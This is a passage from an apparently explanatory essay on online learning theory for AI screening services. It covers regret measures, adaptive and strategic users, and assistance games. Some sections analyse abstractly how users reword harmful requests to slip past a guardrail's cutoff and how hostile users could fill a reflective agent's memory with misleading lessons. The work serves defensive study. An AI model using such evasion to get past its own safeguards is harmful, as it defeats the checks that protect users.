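Two results in Blum and Lykouris limit what a service can promise its users. The first is that the guarantee works for each group's number of mistakes but can be impossible for the average of each group's false-positive and false-negative rates. Suppose a user belongs to one group in which 1% of requests are harmful and another in which 99% are. In the first group, allowing one harmful request raises the average 99 times as much as blocking one harmless request. In the second group, the reverse is true. If the user sends a request that is equally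 likely to be harmful or harmless, blocking it is better for the first group and allowing it is better for the second.

The other result covers services that may never find out whether a blocked request was harmless. Such a service has to let some requests through, or audit some, just to learn. Blum and Lykouris give three algorithms for this case, none of which is best in every respect. The bound for the one most like the method above is larger by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 in the example. It then exceeds the number of requests from any group that sends fewer than about 1,000, so small minorities are the first to lose their protection.

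**Swap regret** is the service's loss minus what it would have lost under the best swap function. A swap function assigns each of the 1,000 rules a replacement, which may be the rule itself. Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* illustrates regret about one's own choices with an investor who finds in hindsight that every time he bought IBM, he should have bought Microsoft. Swap regret is never lower than ordinary regret, because a swap function can replace every rule with the same one.

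Game theorists care about swap regret because, when several learners face each other and all keep it sublinear, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, where no player can gain by systematically replacing one action with another. Low ordinary regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the action a player draws may reveal information about the other players' actions that the player could gain by using.

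The algorithm in Blum and Mansour runs N copies of a learner such as Hedge, one for each rule:

1. Copy i recommends, as a set of probabilities, what to use in place of rule i.
2. The algorithm finds probabilities for the rules that these recommendations leave unchanged. Picking a rule with those probabilities, and then replacing it as its copy recommends, gives every rule the same chance as before.
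3. The service picks a rule with those probabilities and observes the losses.
4. Each copy receives a share of the losses equal to the probability of its rule.

The copies' losses add up to the service's loss, so the sum of their regrets bounds the swap regret. N appears outside the logarithm in the table because of this sum.

For a long time nobody knew whether this was necessary. With N rules, the older method needs about (N ln N)/ε² rounds to bring swap regret down to ε per round. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that needs about (log N)^(1/ε), ignoring smaller factors. That is far fewer rounds when N is huge and ε is fixed, but the exponent makes the method useless for the screening service. To reach 0.2 per round with 1,000 rules, the older method needs roughly 170,000 rounds, up to a constant, and the newer one more than 10^20.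 The paper also proves that any method needs either nearly N/ε² rounds or a number exponential in a power of 1/ε, even against an oblivious adversary.

The achievable swap regret depends heavily on the structure of the problem. When each decision combines d yes-or-no choices, the number of possible decisions can be exponential in d. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) shows that an adversary can then force swap regret of order T/(log T)⁶ unless T is enormous. But when the decision is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is convex, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves roughly √(T log T), even though there are infinitely many possible decisions.

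### When lower regret means worse performance

A stronger guarantee does not always mean fewer mistakes. Blum and Mansour describe a case where every rule errs with probability one half, except that the rules take turns being very slightly better. With 1,000 rules and a million requests, each turn lasts 1,000 requests, and the rule whose turn it is errs with a probability one millionth below one half. The best possible policy switches to each rule for its turn, which saves about one mistake on average over the million requests. But each rule is used for only 1,000 requests, and by chance some other rule will have made about 51 fewer mistakes on them. Summed over all 1,000 rules, this gives the policy a swap regret of about 51,000. Sticking to a single rule has a swap regret of only about 1,620, although it makes slightly more mistakes on average.

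*Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) compares whole algorithms in continuous time, where the counterpart of Hedge is called replicator dynamics. The regret of replicator dynamics stays below a constant for all time, a guarantee that three other standard learners lack. In one test with two actions, whose payoffs are sine waves of opposite sign, replicator dynamics has an average payoff of zero, while the other three average 0.18, 0.33 and 0.18.

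The cause is a delay, because replicator dynamics favours the action with the highest total payoff so far, and that total peaks just as the action's current payoff turns negative. Each fixed action also earns zero on average, so the guarantee holds but only ensures a long-run average of at least zero. When one of the actions instead has a steady payoff of 0.5, the ranking reverses. The three learners without the guarantee earn between 0.37 and 0.47, and replicator dynamics does better than all of them because its long-run average cannot fall below 0.5.

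Two algorithms with the same regret guarantee can also earn different totals. Abdelraouf and Shamma prove that a version of replicator dynamics that extrapolates recent payoff trends never earns less in total than the standard version, and sometimes earns more, for any payoffs that change smoothly. Hostile users have no reason to keep payoffs smooth. The proof also compares the two versions on the same payoffs, so it leaves out users who would have reacted differently to each.

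### The competitive ratio

Some researchers use a benchmark that may change its decision in every round, and divide the algorithm's loss by the benchmark's instead of subtracting. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of c if its loss is never more than c times that of the best possible sequence of decisions, plus a constant. No such guarantee exists for the screening service, because the best sequence makes no mistakes if some rule is right on each request, and any multiple of zero is zero. The ratio is more useful when changing a decision adds to the loss, so that even the best sequence has some loss.

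Low regret and a constant competitive ratio can be incompatible. Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, proved that for one common class of problems with switching costs, no algorithm has both, not even a randomized one with only a single number to set. To follow one of their proofs, suppose the number is the strictness of a guardrail, from 0 to 1, and changing it costs as much as the distance moved. It starts at 0, and at first each round costs 0.5 at setting 0 and nothing at setting 1. The learner sees these costs before it acts.

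- If the learner moves towards 1, the adversary waits until the move has cost more than staying at 0 would have, then reverses the costs so that 0 is free for the rest of the phase. The learner has some regret in every such phase, and over many phases this adds up to regret proportional to T.
- If the learner stays at 0, the adversary leaves the costs alone for, say, 1,000 rounds. The learner pays 500, whereas moving to 1 and back would have cost 2. The adversary can make the ratio as large as it likes by waiting longer.

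For problems with a single number to set, Andrew and colleagues also give an algorithm that trades regret against competitive ratio. With a parameter θ of at least 1, its competitive ratio is 1 + θ and its regret is of order T/θ or θ, whichever is larger. Regret of order √T therefore requires θ of order √T, so the competitive ratio also grows as √T.

Other problems allow both a good competitive ratio and low regret. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, consider systems that incur a penalty for moving between states. They combine an algorithm that has a good competitive ratio with others that have low regret. The combined algorithm keeps the competitive ratio and has low regret on every time interval.

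Researchers know exactly how much slack is necessary in one problem, where a computer must acknowledge the data packets it receives. Each acknowledgment adds a penalty of 1 and covers all the waiting packets, but waiting also adds a penalty. No algorithm without random choices can guarantee a total penalty below twice the optimum. The same trade-off arises when a service decides how often to call in a reviewer to clear a queue of flagged requests.

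*Simultaneous Competitive and Regret Guarantees for TCP Acknowledgment* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns which of several policies is best while its loss never exceeds 2 + ε times the optimum, however its random choices turn out. The algorithm tracks how much more loss it can incur without breaking that limit. It experiments with the policies in proportion to this margin and falls back on a cautious method when the margin runs low. The slack ε adds only a term of order log(1/ε) to the regret, so the algorithm can still learn even with a limit of 2.01. With a limit of exactly 2, every algorithm has regret proportional to the optimal loss on some inputs.

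## Users who respond to the system's past behaviour

Suppose the users in the running example base their later requests on the first rule the screening service picks. If it picks rule 17, they send only requests that all 1,000 rules get wrong from then on. If it picks any other rule, they send only requests that every rule gets right. A service that starts with rule 17 makes 999,999 mistakes in a million requests. Its regret is still zero, because regret is calculated on the requests that actually came, and every fixed rule gets the same 999,999 of them wrong.

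The benchmark is scored on requests that the service itself provoked. If the service had used rule 18 from the start, it would have made no mistakes. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that an algorithm can exploit this way of scoring. If some action makes the users impose a loss of 1 on every action in the next round, an algorithm that keeps repeating it will have almost no regret, because the alternatives are scored on the same losses and do about as badly.

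### Policy regret

To repair the benchmark, the loss in each round has to depend on everything the learner has done so far. Write f_t(a₁, …, a_t) for the loss in round t after the actions a₁ to a_t. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total with

min over h in H of [f₁(h) + f₂(a₁, h) + … + f_T(a₁, …, a_{T−1}, h)],

which is the loss of a rule h that somehow acts in secret while the users go on reacting to the learner's own choices. Policy regret replaces this with the loss h would really have had if the learner had used it from the start:

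Policy regret = E[f₁(a₁) + … + f_T(a₁, …, a_T)] − min over h in H of [f₁(h) + f₂(h, h) + … + f_T(h, …, h)]

E is the average over the learner's random choices. The two definitions agree against an oblivious adversary, because the learner's earlier actions don't affect the loss. The definitions differ by 999,999 in the opening example.

A learner can also do well by one measure and badly by the other when nobody is hostile. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider a version where mutual betrayal pays each player 0.2 per round. If both players keep their ordinary regret sublinear, they settle into mutual betrayal. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the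 other player's last move, each earns 0.6 per round. Yet tit-for-tat has linear ordinary regret, because betrayal would have paid more against the other player's cooperative moves. That regret disappears if the benchmark accounts for the other player's retaliation.

Policy regret is the better measure, but no algorithm can keep it sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with the first-choice example. The learner has a positive probability p of choosing some action first, and an adversary that punishes the learner forever for starting with it causes an expected policy regret of about pT. With 1,000 equally likely rules, that is only about 1,000 mistakes, but the adversary can do more damage by punishing every first choice except the one the service is least likely to make. The service then has at least a 99.9% chance of making 999,999 mistakes, while using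 the spared rule from the start would have caused none.

Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that responds to more than the first round. It runs its own copy of Exp3, the standard algorithm for bandit feedback, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will pick it in that round. This resembles attackers who put most effort into the defence most likely to be in force. With two rules, Exp3's expected loss is at least 0.5 in every round, or at least 500,000 over a million requests. If the service had used either rule throughout, the simulated copy would have moved away from it, and the total loss would have been sublinear in the number of requests.

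### Playing in blocks

Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the adversary forgets. An adversary has a memory of m if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues show how to convert any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret against such an adversary:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds each, where τ is greater than m.
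2. At the start of a block, ask the bandit algorithm for an action, and repeat that action until the block ends.
3. At the end of the block, report the average loss to the bandit algorithm as if the whole block had been a single round.

After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers nothing except the current action. It therefore behaves exactly as it would have if the learner had used that action from the start, and the remaining losses in the block are the ones the policy-regret benchmark needs. Only the first m rounds can be misleading, and they distort the comparison by at most m. If the bandit algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), this gives

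Policy regret ≤ τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by τ because each block lasts τ rounds. The second is the total distortion at the starts of blocks, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the distortion but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When R(J) grows as √J, a block length proportional to T^(1/3) best balances these effects, and the policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million requests, compared with 1,000 if it grew as √T.

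The constants strongly affect how useful the guarantee is. For Exp3 with N actions, Arora and colleagues use R(J) = √(7JN ln N). With ten rules (N = 10), a million requests and the best block length for each memory, the resulting regret bound is about 103,000 for a memory of one request, 222,000 for a memory of ten and 478,000 for a memory of 100. For a memory of 1,000, the bound exceeds the number of requests, so it guarantees nothing. With all 1,000 rules, the bound is about 689,000 even for a memory of one.

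The service has to know m to choose these block lengths. If it doesn't know m, it can choose τ from T and N alone, but the bound then grows in proportion to m + 1 instead of m^(1/3), and still holds only if τ exceeds m. The same construction works for the richer benchmarks of the previous section, giving policy versions of swap regret and of regret against a comparator that switches a limited number of times.

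### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could recover √T regret. No algorithm can, even if the adversary's only reaction is to add a loss of 1 whenever the learner changes its action. An adversary that imposes this switching cost has a memory of one, because the added loss depends only on the learner's current and previous actions.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, prove this with two actions. The loss of one action drifts randomly from round to round. The loss of the other is either always higher or always lower by T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this gap is 0.01. A learner that stays with one action learns nothing about which is better. Switching lets it compare the two, but the random change in that round is typically 100 times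 as large as the gap. The learner therefore needs about 10,000 switches to tell which action is better, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it makes far fewer, it can only guess, and a wrong guess also adds 10,000.

In this construction the losses eventually leave the range from 0 to 1, so it didn't quite settle the standard problem. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, fixed that with a different random process. To get the loss level for a round, they write the round's number in binary, change its last 1 to a 0, and add a small random step to the level of the round with the resulting number. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176. Over a million rounds, every level is the sum of at most 20 steps, so the losses rarely leave that range. A single switch still reveals little, because it gives the learner a comparison for at most 20 rounds.

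With full information, switching costs do no such harm, because known algorithms keep regret at order √T while switching only about √T times. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that an adversary with a memory of two can remove the advantage of full information. In each round, the adversary gives both actions the same loss, which is the loss the learner's previous action would have had in the bandit problem, plus 1 if that action was a switch. The learner sees both losses, but because they are equal, it learns nothing about what a different choice in the previous round would have led to.

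The table gives the growth rate of the best achievable policy regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. The full-information lower bound for a memory of two or more is for the setting where losses can drift.

| What the loss depends on | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The current action only | √T | √T |
| The current action, plus a switching cost | √T | T^(2/3) |
| The current action and the last one, in any way | between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
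| The current action and the last m, for a fixed m of at least 2 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| All actions so far | T | T |

These lower bounds are more useful for estimating how fast mistakes must grow than how many there must be. For ten rules and a million requests, the explicit lower bound in Dekel and colleagues is only about 11 mistakes, while blocking guarantees at most about 103,000. The lowest achievable number could be almost anywhere in between.

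The T^(2/3) rate also depends on an adversary that changes the losses from round to round in a carefully correlated way. If the losses in different rounds are independent random draws, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a learner needs only about log log T switches to bring its regret back to roughly √T.

An opponent that always reacts in the same way can have a similar effect. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies tasks in which each round is an episode of several steps, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. The learner chooses a policy for the whole episode, and the opponent responds to the learner's recent policies. The learner can achieve policy regret of order √T if the opponent has bounded memory, never changes how it reacts, and reacts similarly to similar policies.

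Without the last condition, the learner may have to try every policy separately. A system that chooses between two responses in each of 20 situations has 2²⁰ policies, slightly over a million, so its regret could grow in proportion to T for about a million rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to learners that see only part of the state, and to opponents whose memory fades geometrically instead of stopping at m.

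A self-interested user who always gives the best response to the current policy satisfies the first two conditions, and the benchmark then amounts to Stackelberg regret. Attackers who invent new techniques do not satisfy them, because they change how they react.

### Do users have bounded memory?

These theorems count memory in rounds, and a busy service handles many rounds between one user's requests. In the running example, 10,000 users send 100 requests each. If they take turns, 9,999 other requests arrive between two consecutive requests from the same user. A user who remembers only whether their last request was refused therefore gives the adversary a memory of 10,000 rounds. The blocking bound for ten rules already guarantees nothing at a memory of 1,000 rounds.

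Running a separate learner for each user would cut the memory to one, but it would also cut the horizon to 100 requests. The bound for ten rules would then exceed 200 mistakes per user. Separate learners also help only if users don't talk to each other.

A coordinated campaign can record every prompt it has tried and the result, so its memory has no natural limit. But the guarantees depend on whether the campaign reacts to what the system did. A group that decides in advance to flood a service on a certain date, whatever the service does until then, is an oblivious adversary, and ordinary regret bounds cover it. If the group instead tests wordings and shares the ones that work, it is reacting to the system, and if its record of past attempts determines its requests for months, nothing guarantees sublinear policy regret.

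Liu and colleagues observe that an early deviation can affect opponents' behaviour long after they have forgotten it, because their own actions carry the information forward. In a forum where each member reads only the latest post, the first member might report that the service refused a harmless request and call for revenge. Each later member then joins in and repeats the call. A year later, the service's first decision would still determine how people treat it, even though nobody remembers more than one post. These users act like the first-choice adversary, and Liu and colleagues prove that a memory of one round can be enough to rule out sublinear regret when players pass information along in this way.

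An alternative condition is fading memory. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any given reaction may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 0.5 and L = 10, the difference is at most about 0.05%. Combined with a limit on how quickly the comparator changes, this condition makes sublinear regret possible in principle, but the general method requires solving an optimisation problem that may be intractable.

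One of their efficient methods, which has a guarantee for a weaker form of regret, requires γ to be at most 1/8 when there are two players. At that value, the probability of a reaction can differ by a factor of at most 8/7 between any two histories. A user who normally swears at the system 10% of the time could do so at most about 11.4% of the time after a string of refusals. That limit seems unrealistic for people who have just been refused, and even more so for attackers.

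*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) puts no limit on how far back users can remember, but limits how strongly they can react. In this model, the past can shift the expected loss of any action in round t by at most ε_t, and over any stretch of rounds these shifts can total at most a constant times the square root of the number of rounds. With a constant of 1, the total over a million requests is at most 1,000. Ordinary and policy regret can then differ by at most about 1,000, so an algorithm like Hedge is nearly as good by either measure.

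This is plausible when a few people hold grudges and everyone else ignores the system's history. A campaign involving 1% of the requests could break it, since 10,000 requests turning from harmless to harmful could shift the total loss by 10,000. A switching cost can also break it, even though its memory is only one round.

An operator can't prove mathematically which of these assumptions fits its product, but it could look for evidence by changing a rule for some users at random and measuring how long their behaviour differs from that of other users. This test would detect habits and short-lived grudges, but it would be less informative about a campaign that spreads from the affected users to everyone else, because the comparison group's behaviour would change too.

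### Assistants and agents with memory

Two results from 2026 apply these ideas to AI assistants. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is, and the assistant must infer what to do from the human's action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the human's preference can change in every round, and compares the pair with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. If the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance, efficient algorithms let the pair earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward, minus a regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the human and assistant agree on a code beforehand, the regret falls to order √T.

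If preferences may depend on what happened earlier, regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds, T. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the human and assistant together earn 1 whenever the assistant guesses the preference correctly. In hindsight, a fixed pair of policies can ignore the rarest preference and be right at least two-thirds of the time. But in each round, there is some preference that the pair communicates with probability at most one half, and an adversary that has watched the whole game can identify and choose it. The regret is then at least T/6, or about 167,000 over a million rounds. As the number of signals grows, with one more preference than signals, the lower bound approaches T/2.

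This is a failure of ordinary regret, because the benchmark is scored on the preferences that actually occurred. Hedge avoids it because an adversary cannot see its current random choice. The human and the assistant also choose randomly, but they do so separately, so they cannot both switch to the same secret code at once, as a single learner controlling both could. The human in this model is fully cooperative, and the damage comes from whatever determines the preferences, which could be a third party who sets the human's tasks after studying how the two work together.

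The other result concerns agents whose weights stay fixed but which write down lessons from past tasks and reuse them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, compare such an agent with other complete procedures for learning and acting. As in policy regret, each procedure is judged on the history it would have produced itself. It cannot borrow a lesson that only the real agent discovered, and it has to respect the same resource budget. In simplified form, their main bound is

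Regret ≤ A + T·(δ + (1 − ρ)^k) + D + U.

A is the number of tasks that pass while the agent is still producing useful lessons. δ is how far the lessons it finds fall short of the best ones, per task. ρ is the minimum probability that an attempt to write a lesson succeeds, and k is the number of attempts. D covers differences between the real agent and an idealised reference agent, and U covers the remaining losses, such as those from choosing among lessons. If ρ is 0.1 and k is 50, the chance that every attempt fails is about 0.5%, which adds about 5,150 to the bound over a million tasks. Average regret vanishes if every term grows more slowly than T.

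Three assumptions do most of the work:

- **Reliable generation.** Whatever has happened so far, the next attempt must have a probability of at least ρ of producing a useful lesson that the agent checks, keeps and can find again.
- **Stable deployment.** The real agent must behave almost like the reference agent, because a small difference in memory can affect every later task. Without a limit on how far such effects spread, a discrepancy of one in a million per task already allows a difference of T over a million tasks.
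- **Hard budgets.** The agent must stay within its resource limits on every run. Those limits also cap the total effect of the discrepancies.

Li and colleagues construct an agent that satisfies all the conditions. Over 1,001,000 tasks, its regret is at most about 2,700, while an agent that never reflects has a regret of 1,001,000. Its comparator class contains only two procedures, one that repairs its mistake immediately and one that never reflects. The proofs have been checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, so the bound follows from the assumptions. The developer of a given product has to establish whether it meets those assumptions.

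Hostile users make the first assumption especially hard to meet, because the minimum ρ has to hold after every possible history, including one in which someone has filled the agent's memory with misleading experience. If that person can push the chance of a useful lesson towards zero, more attempts no longer help. These agents also still face the first-choice adversary. If an environment punishes one early decision forever, and the comparator class contains a procedure that would have avoided that decision, at least one of the conditions must fail.

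## Users who game the system for their own ends

Strategic classification is the problem of learning from users who disguise their requests to get a favourable decision. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the field and distinguishes gaming from improvement. An applicant who changes schools to get a better class ranking is gaming an admissions system, while one who studies harder becomes a better candidate. The theorems below concern gaming, so disguising a harmful request changes the input the service receives but does not make the request less harmful.

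In each round, the service commits to a rule. The user sees the rule and submits whichever version of the request gets the best result for the least effort. The service sees only that version and learns afterwards whether the request was harmful.

Suppose again that a guardrail blocks every request with a risk score above some cutoff. Half of the million requests are harmless and score 0.40. The other half are harmful and score 0.55, but their senders can lower the score by up to 0.10 through rewording, and they reword only as much as they need to. With a cutoff of 0.50, they all reword to 0.50 and get through, so the service makes 500,000 mistakes. Judging by the logs, a cutoff of 0.49 would have made no mistakes, because it would have blocked everything at 0.50 and nothing at 0.40, so ordinary regret against that cutoff is 500,000. But if the service had used 0.49, the same users would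 have reworded to 0.49, and it would have made just as many mistakes.

Stackelberg regret, named after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first, scores each rule on what users would have submitted in response to it:

Stackelberg regret = [ℓ₁(a₁, r₁(a₁)) + … + ℓ_T(a_T, r_T(a_T))] − min over h in H of [ℓ₁(h, r₁(h)) + … + ℓ_T(h, r_T(h))]

Here r_t(h) is the version that the user in round t submits when rule h is in force. Ordinary regret replaces r_t(h) in the minimum with r_t(a_t), the version the service actually received. If the only cutoffs are 0.49 and 0.50, the service's Stackelberg regret is zero. If 0.40 is also available, the regret rises to 500,000, because the harmful requests cannot get below 0.45. Stackelberg regret is the special case of policy regret in which users react only to the current rule.

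### When one guarantee rules out the other

No algorithm can keep both kinds of regret sublinear in every such problem. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) proves this with a spam filter that classifies each email by two numerical features. Spam makes up 20% of the emails. All senders, honest or not, can shift an email's features by a distance of at most 0.1. The filter has two rules, called A and B here, and the table gives the share of emails each rule misclassifies.

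| | If senders have adapted to A | If senders have adapted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 20% | 90% |
| Rule B | 5% | 25% |

Once senders adapt to A, everything gets through, so A errs on the 20% of emails that are spam. Once they adapt to B, all the spam still gets through, and B also blocks legitimate emails that make up 5% of the total. A is therefore the better rule. But B looks far better in logs collected while A was in use, because the spammers weren't trying to get past B. A looks terrible in logs collected while B was in use, because most legitimate senders would have adjusted their emails to A but had no reason to do so then.

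This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. B makes fewer mistakes than A on any given set of emails, yet always using B leads to more mistakes than always using A. If the filter uses A for a fraction p of the T emails, its expected ordinary regret is 0.15pT and its expected Stackelberg regret is 0.05(1 − p)T. Ordinary regret is sublinear only if p tends to zero, and Stackelberg regret only if p tends to one. Over a million emails, always using A leads to 200,000 mistakes and an ordinary regret of 150,000, while always using B leads to 250,000 mistakes and an ordinary regret of zero.

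When users adapt to the current rule, a service should look for a bound on Stackelberg regret. If it compares rules by replaying its logs, it will settle on rule B and measure a regret of zero while making 50,000 more mistakes than necessary. A live comparison, like the one Cursor ran for Composer, avoids this because each group of users responds to the version it faces. If users cannot respond to the rule, the regret measured from logs is the same as Stackelberg regret. A bound on Stackelberg regret assumes that users act in their own interest, so it may not hold against saboteurs.

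Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm for low Stackelberg regret, called Grinder, which must be given the maximum distance δ that a sender can shift an email. The email's true features lie within δ of the submitted ones, so anything the sender might have submitted in response to a different rule lies within 2δ. Grinder can work out the loss of any rule whose boundary is further away than that, because the rule would have classified all those versions the same way. Only the losses of rules with nearer boundaries remain uncertain. The regret bound is √T times a factor that depends on how finely Grinder has to divide the set of possible rules. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that, on the worst inputs, this factor can make the bound proportional to T.

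### Counting the disguises

Distance is an awkward measure for text, so theorists often use a manipulation graph instead. Its points are the possible versions of a request, and a line joins two versions if a user who has one could submit the other. Δ is the largest number of other versions any one user could submit. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang use this model in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2024) to show how badly a standard method can fail.

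The halving algorithm applies when some rule on the list is always right. It follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever it errs, at least half of those rules erred too, and it discards the ones that did. With 1,000 rules and no users disguising themselves, it makes at most nine mistakes.

Suppose a user has a harmless question that they could rephrase in 1,000 ways. Rule 1 allows only phrasing 1, rule 2 allows only phrasing 2, and so on. Under any single rule, the user would choose the phrasing it allows and get an answer, so every rule handles this user correctly. But only one rule in 1,000 allows each phrasing, so a majority vote blocks them all. The user sees no point in rephrasing and submits the original question, which the service wrongly blocks. Since no single rule would have made this mistake, the algorithm discards none of them, and the service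 repeats the mistake every time the question arrives.

Letting the rules vote on outcomes instead doesn't help. Every rule would have let this user through in the end, so the service would allow the original phrasing. Someone whose harmful request starts as phrasing 7 could then switch to the original phrasing and get through, although only rule 7 would have allowed that request. The service sees only the original phrasing, so it can't identify which rule to discard.

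Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem with a vote biased towards allowing. The service allows a version if at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules allow it, and it learns from both kinds of mistake:

- If it wrongly allows a request, it discards every rule that allows the submitted version. That is at least 1/(Δ + 2) of them.
- If it wrongly blocks a request, the user had no allowed version within reach. There are at most Δ + 1 versions within reach, and fewer than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules allowed each one. At least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules must therefore block them all, and the service discards those.

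The service never discards the perfect rule, and after each mistake it discards a fixed fraction of the others, so it makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes. With 1,000 rules (N) and ten disguises (Δ), that is 82 mistakes. If no rule is perfect and the best one makes L* mistakes, a weighted version of the vote makes at most e(Δ + 2)(ln N + L*). This guarantee is much weaker, because if the best rule errs on 2% of a million requests, or 20,000, the bound is about 653,000 mistakes.

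No deterministic algorithm can avoid this dependence on Δ. In the worst case, any such algorithm makes at least Δ − 1 mistakes when some rule is perfect, and at least Δ times as many as the best rule otherwise. The proof uses the example of the phrasings again, with Δ of them. An adversary that knows which versions the service will allow can always find a request it gets wrong:

- If the service allows the original phrasing, the adversary sends a harmful request that can switch to it.
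- If the service blocks the original but allows phrasing j, the adversary sends a harmful request in phrasing j.
- If the service blocks everything, the adversary sends the harmless question.

At most one rule errs on each request. With ten phrasings and a million requests, the service makes a million mistakes. The ten rules together make at most a million, so the best rule makes at most 100,000.

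### Why openness about random choices helps

A service can choose its rule at random, but this helps much more if users see the chosen rule before they respond. If the service keeps it secret, users respond to the probabilities, and Ahmadi and colleagues show that an adversary can still force at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best rule makes. If the service announces the chosen rule, sublinear regret becomes possible.

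The service can tell users which rule it has drawn and still follow the usual advice to hide random choices from an adversary, because the adversary decides which users turn up and must choose the next one before the draw. The users themselves only want approval, and they behave more predictably when they know the rule.

If the service announces the rule it draws each round, Exp3 works without modification, because that rule's loss already reflects the user's response. Its bound for 1,000 rules is still about 117,500 mistakes. The service can learn faster if it occasionally allows everything. Users have no reason to disguise their requests in those rounds, so the service sees the originals and can work out what every rule would have led to. With this method, Ahmadi and colleagues achieve regret of order T^(2/3) against an oblivious adversary and T^(3/4) against an adaptive one, ignoring logarithms.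 In the example, that is roughly 19,000 and 67,000, up to a constant.

Hutton and colleagues improved this to order √(T ln N), even against an adaptive adversary. This matches Hedge's rate without disguises and is about 2,600 in the example, again up to a constant. Their algorithm also learns from blocked requests, which must be in their original form because users disguise a request only if doing so gets it through.

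The algorithm still allows everything in a fraction √((ln N)/T) of rounds, chosen at random, or about 2,600 of the million requests. The regret bound counts each of these as at most one mistake, but a service that handles dangerous subjects may be unable to tolerate even one unscreened request. If the service is restricted to the rules on its list, the extra regret can be of order N, here 1,000.

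Hutton and colleagues also proved the first lower bound for randomised learners when some rule is perfect. For a suitable graph and class of rules with Littlestone dimension d, an adversary can force a number of mistakes of order √(Td) or dΔ, whichever is smaller. In their construction for d = 1, each rule allows a single version. A harmful user can switch to any of these versions except one, and only the rule that allows that version keeps the user out. The learner must guess this rule, and each wrong guess eliminates just one candidate. Randomising can therefore reduce mistakes early on, but once T exceeds dΔ² it no longer beats the known lower bound for deterministic learners. With d = 9 and ten disguises, that happens after 900 requests.

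### How many mistakes a particular graph allows

Bounds in terms of Δ cover the worst graph with that many disguises, and a particular graph may be much easier. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the exact number of mistakes for every graph and class of rules. It extends the trees that define the ordinary Littlestone dimension by replacing the two branches for each request with one branch for wrongly blocking it and one for each version the service might wrongly allow. Blocking reveals the original request, while a wrongly allowed version could have come from several originals.

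The strategic Littlestone dimension, like the ordinary one, is the depth of the deepest such tree. When some rule makes no mistakes, this depth equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic algorithm makes in the worst case.

If users can disguise any request as any other, the dimension is at most 1, even though Δ may be infinite. A rule that allows even one version of a request then allows everyone, because every user can submit that version. The rules therefore differ only in whether they allow everyone or no one, and the service can tell which is right after a single mistake. The right rule is easy to learn but not much use, because if half of the requests are harmful, every rule the service can choose errs on half of them.

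These methods require the service to know which disguises are possible. An expert might be able to list the ways a loan applicant can improve a credit score, but a request to a chatbot has countless paraphrases. Hutton and colleagues cite a result showing that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules instead of its logarithm. If the service can list candidate graphs that include the true one, the algorithm in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The model also idealises users, since, as Podimata notes, people seldom have full information about the rule.

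### Patient users

So far, we have assumed that each user cares only about the current request. Someone who comes back many times may accept a worse result now to mislead the service. A regular customer might refuse a price they would be willing to pay so that the seller's algorithm lowers it. A chatbot user who finds a way to disguise a request might save it until they need it most.

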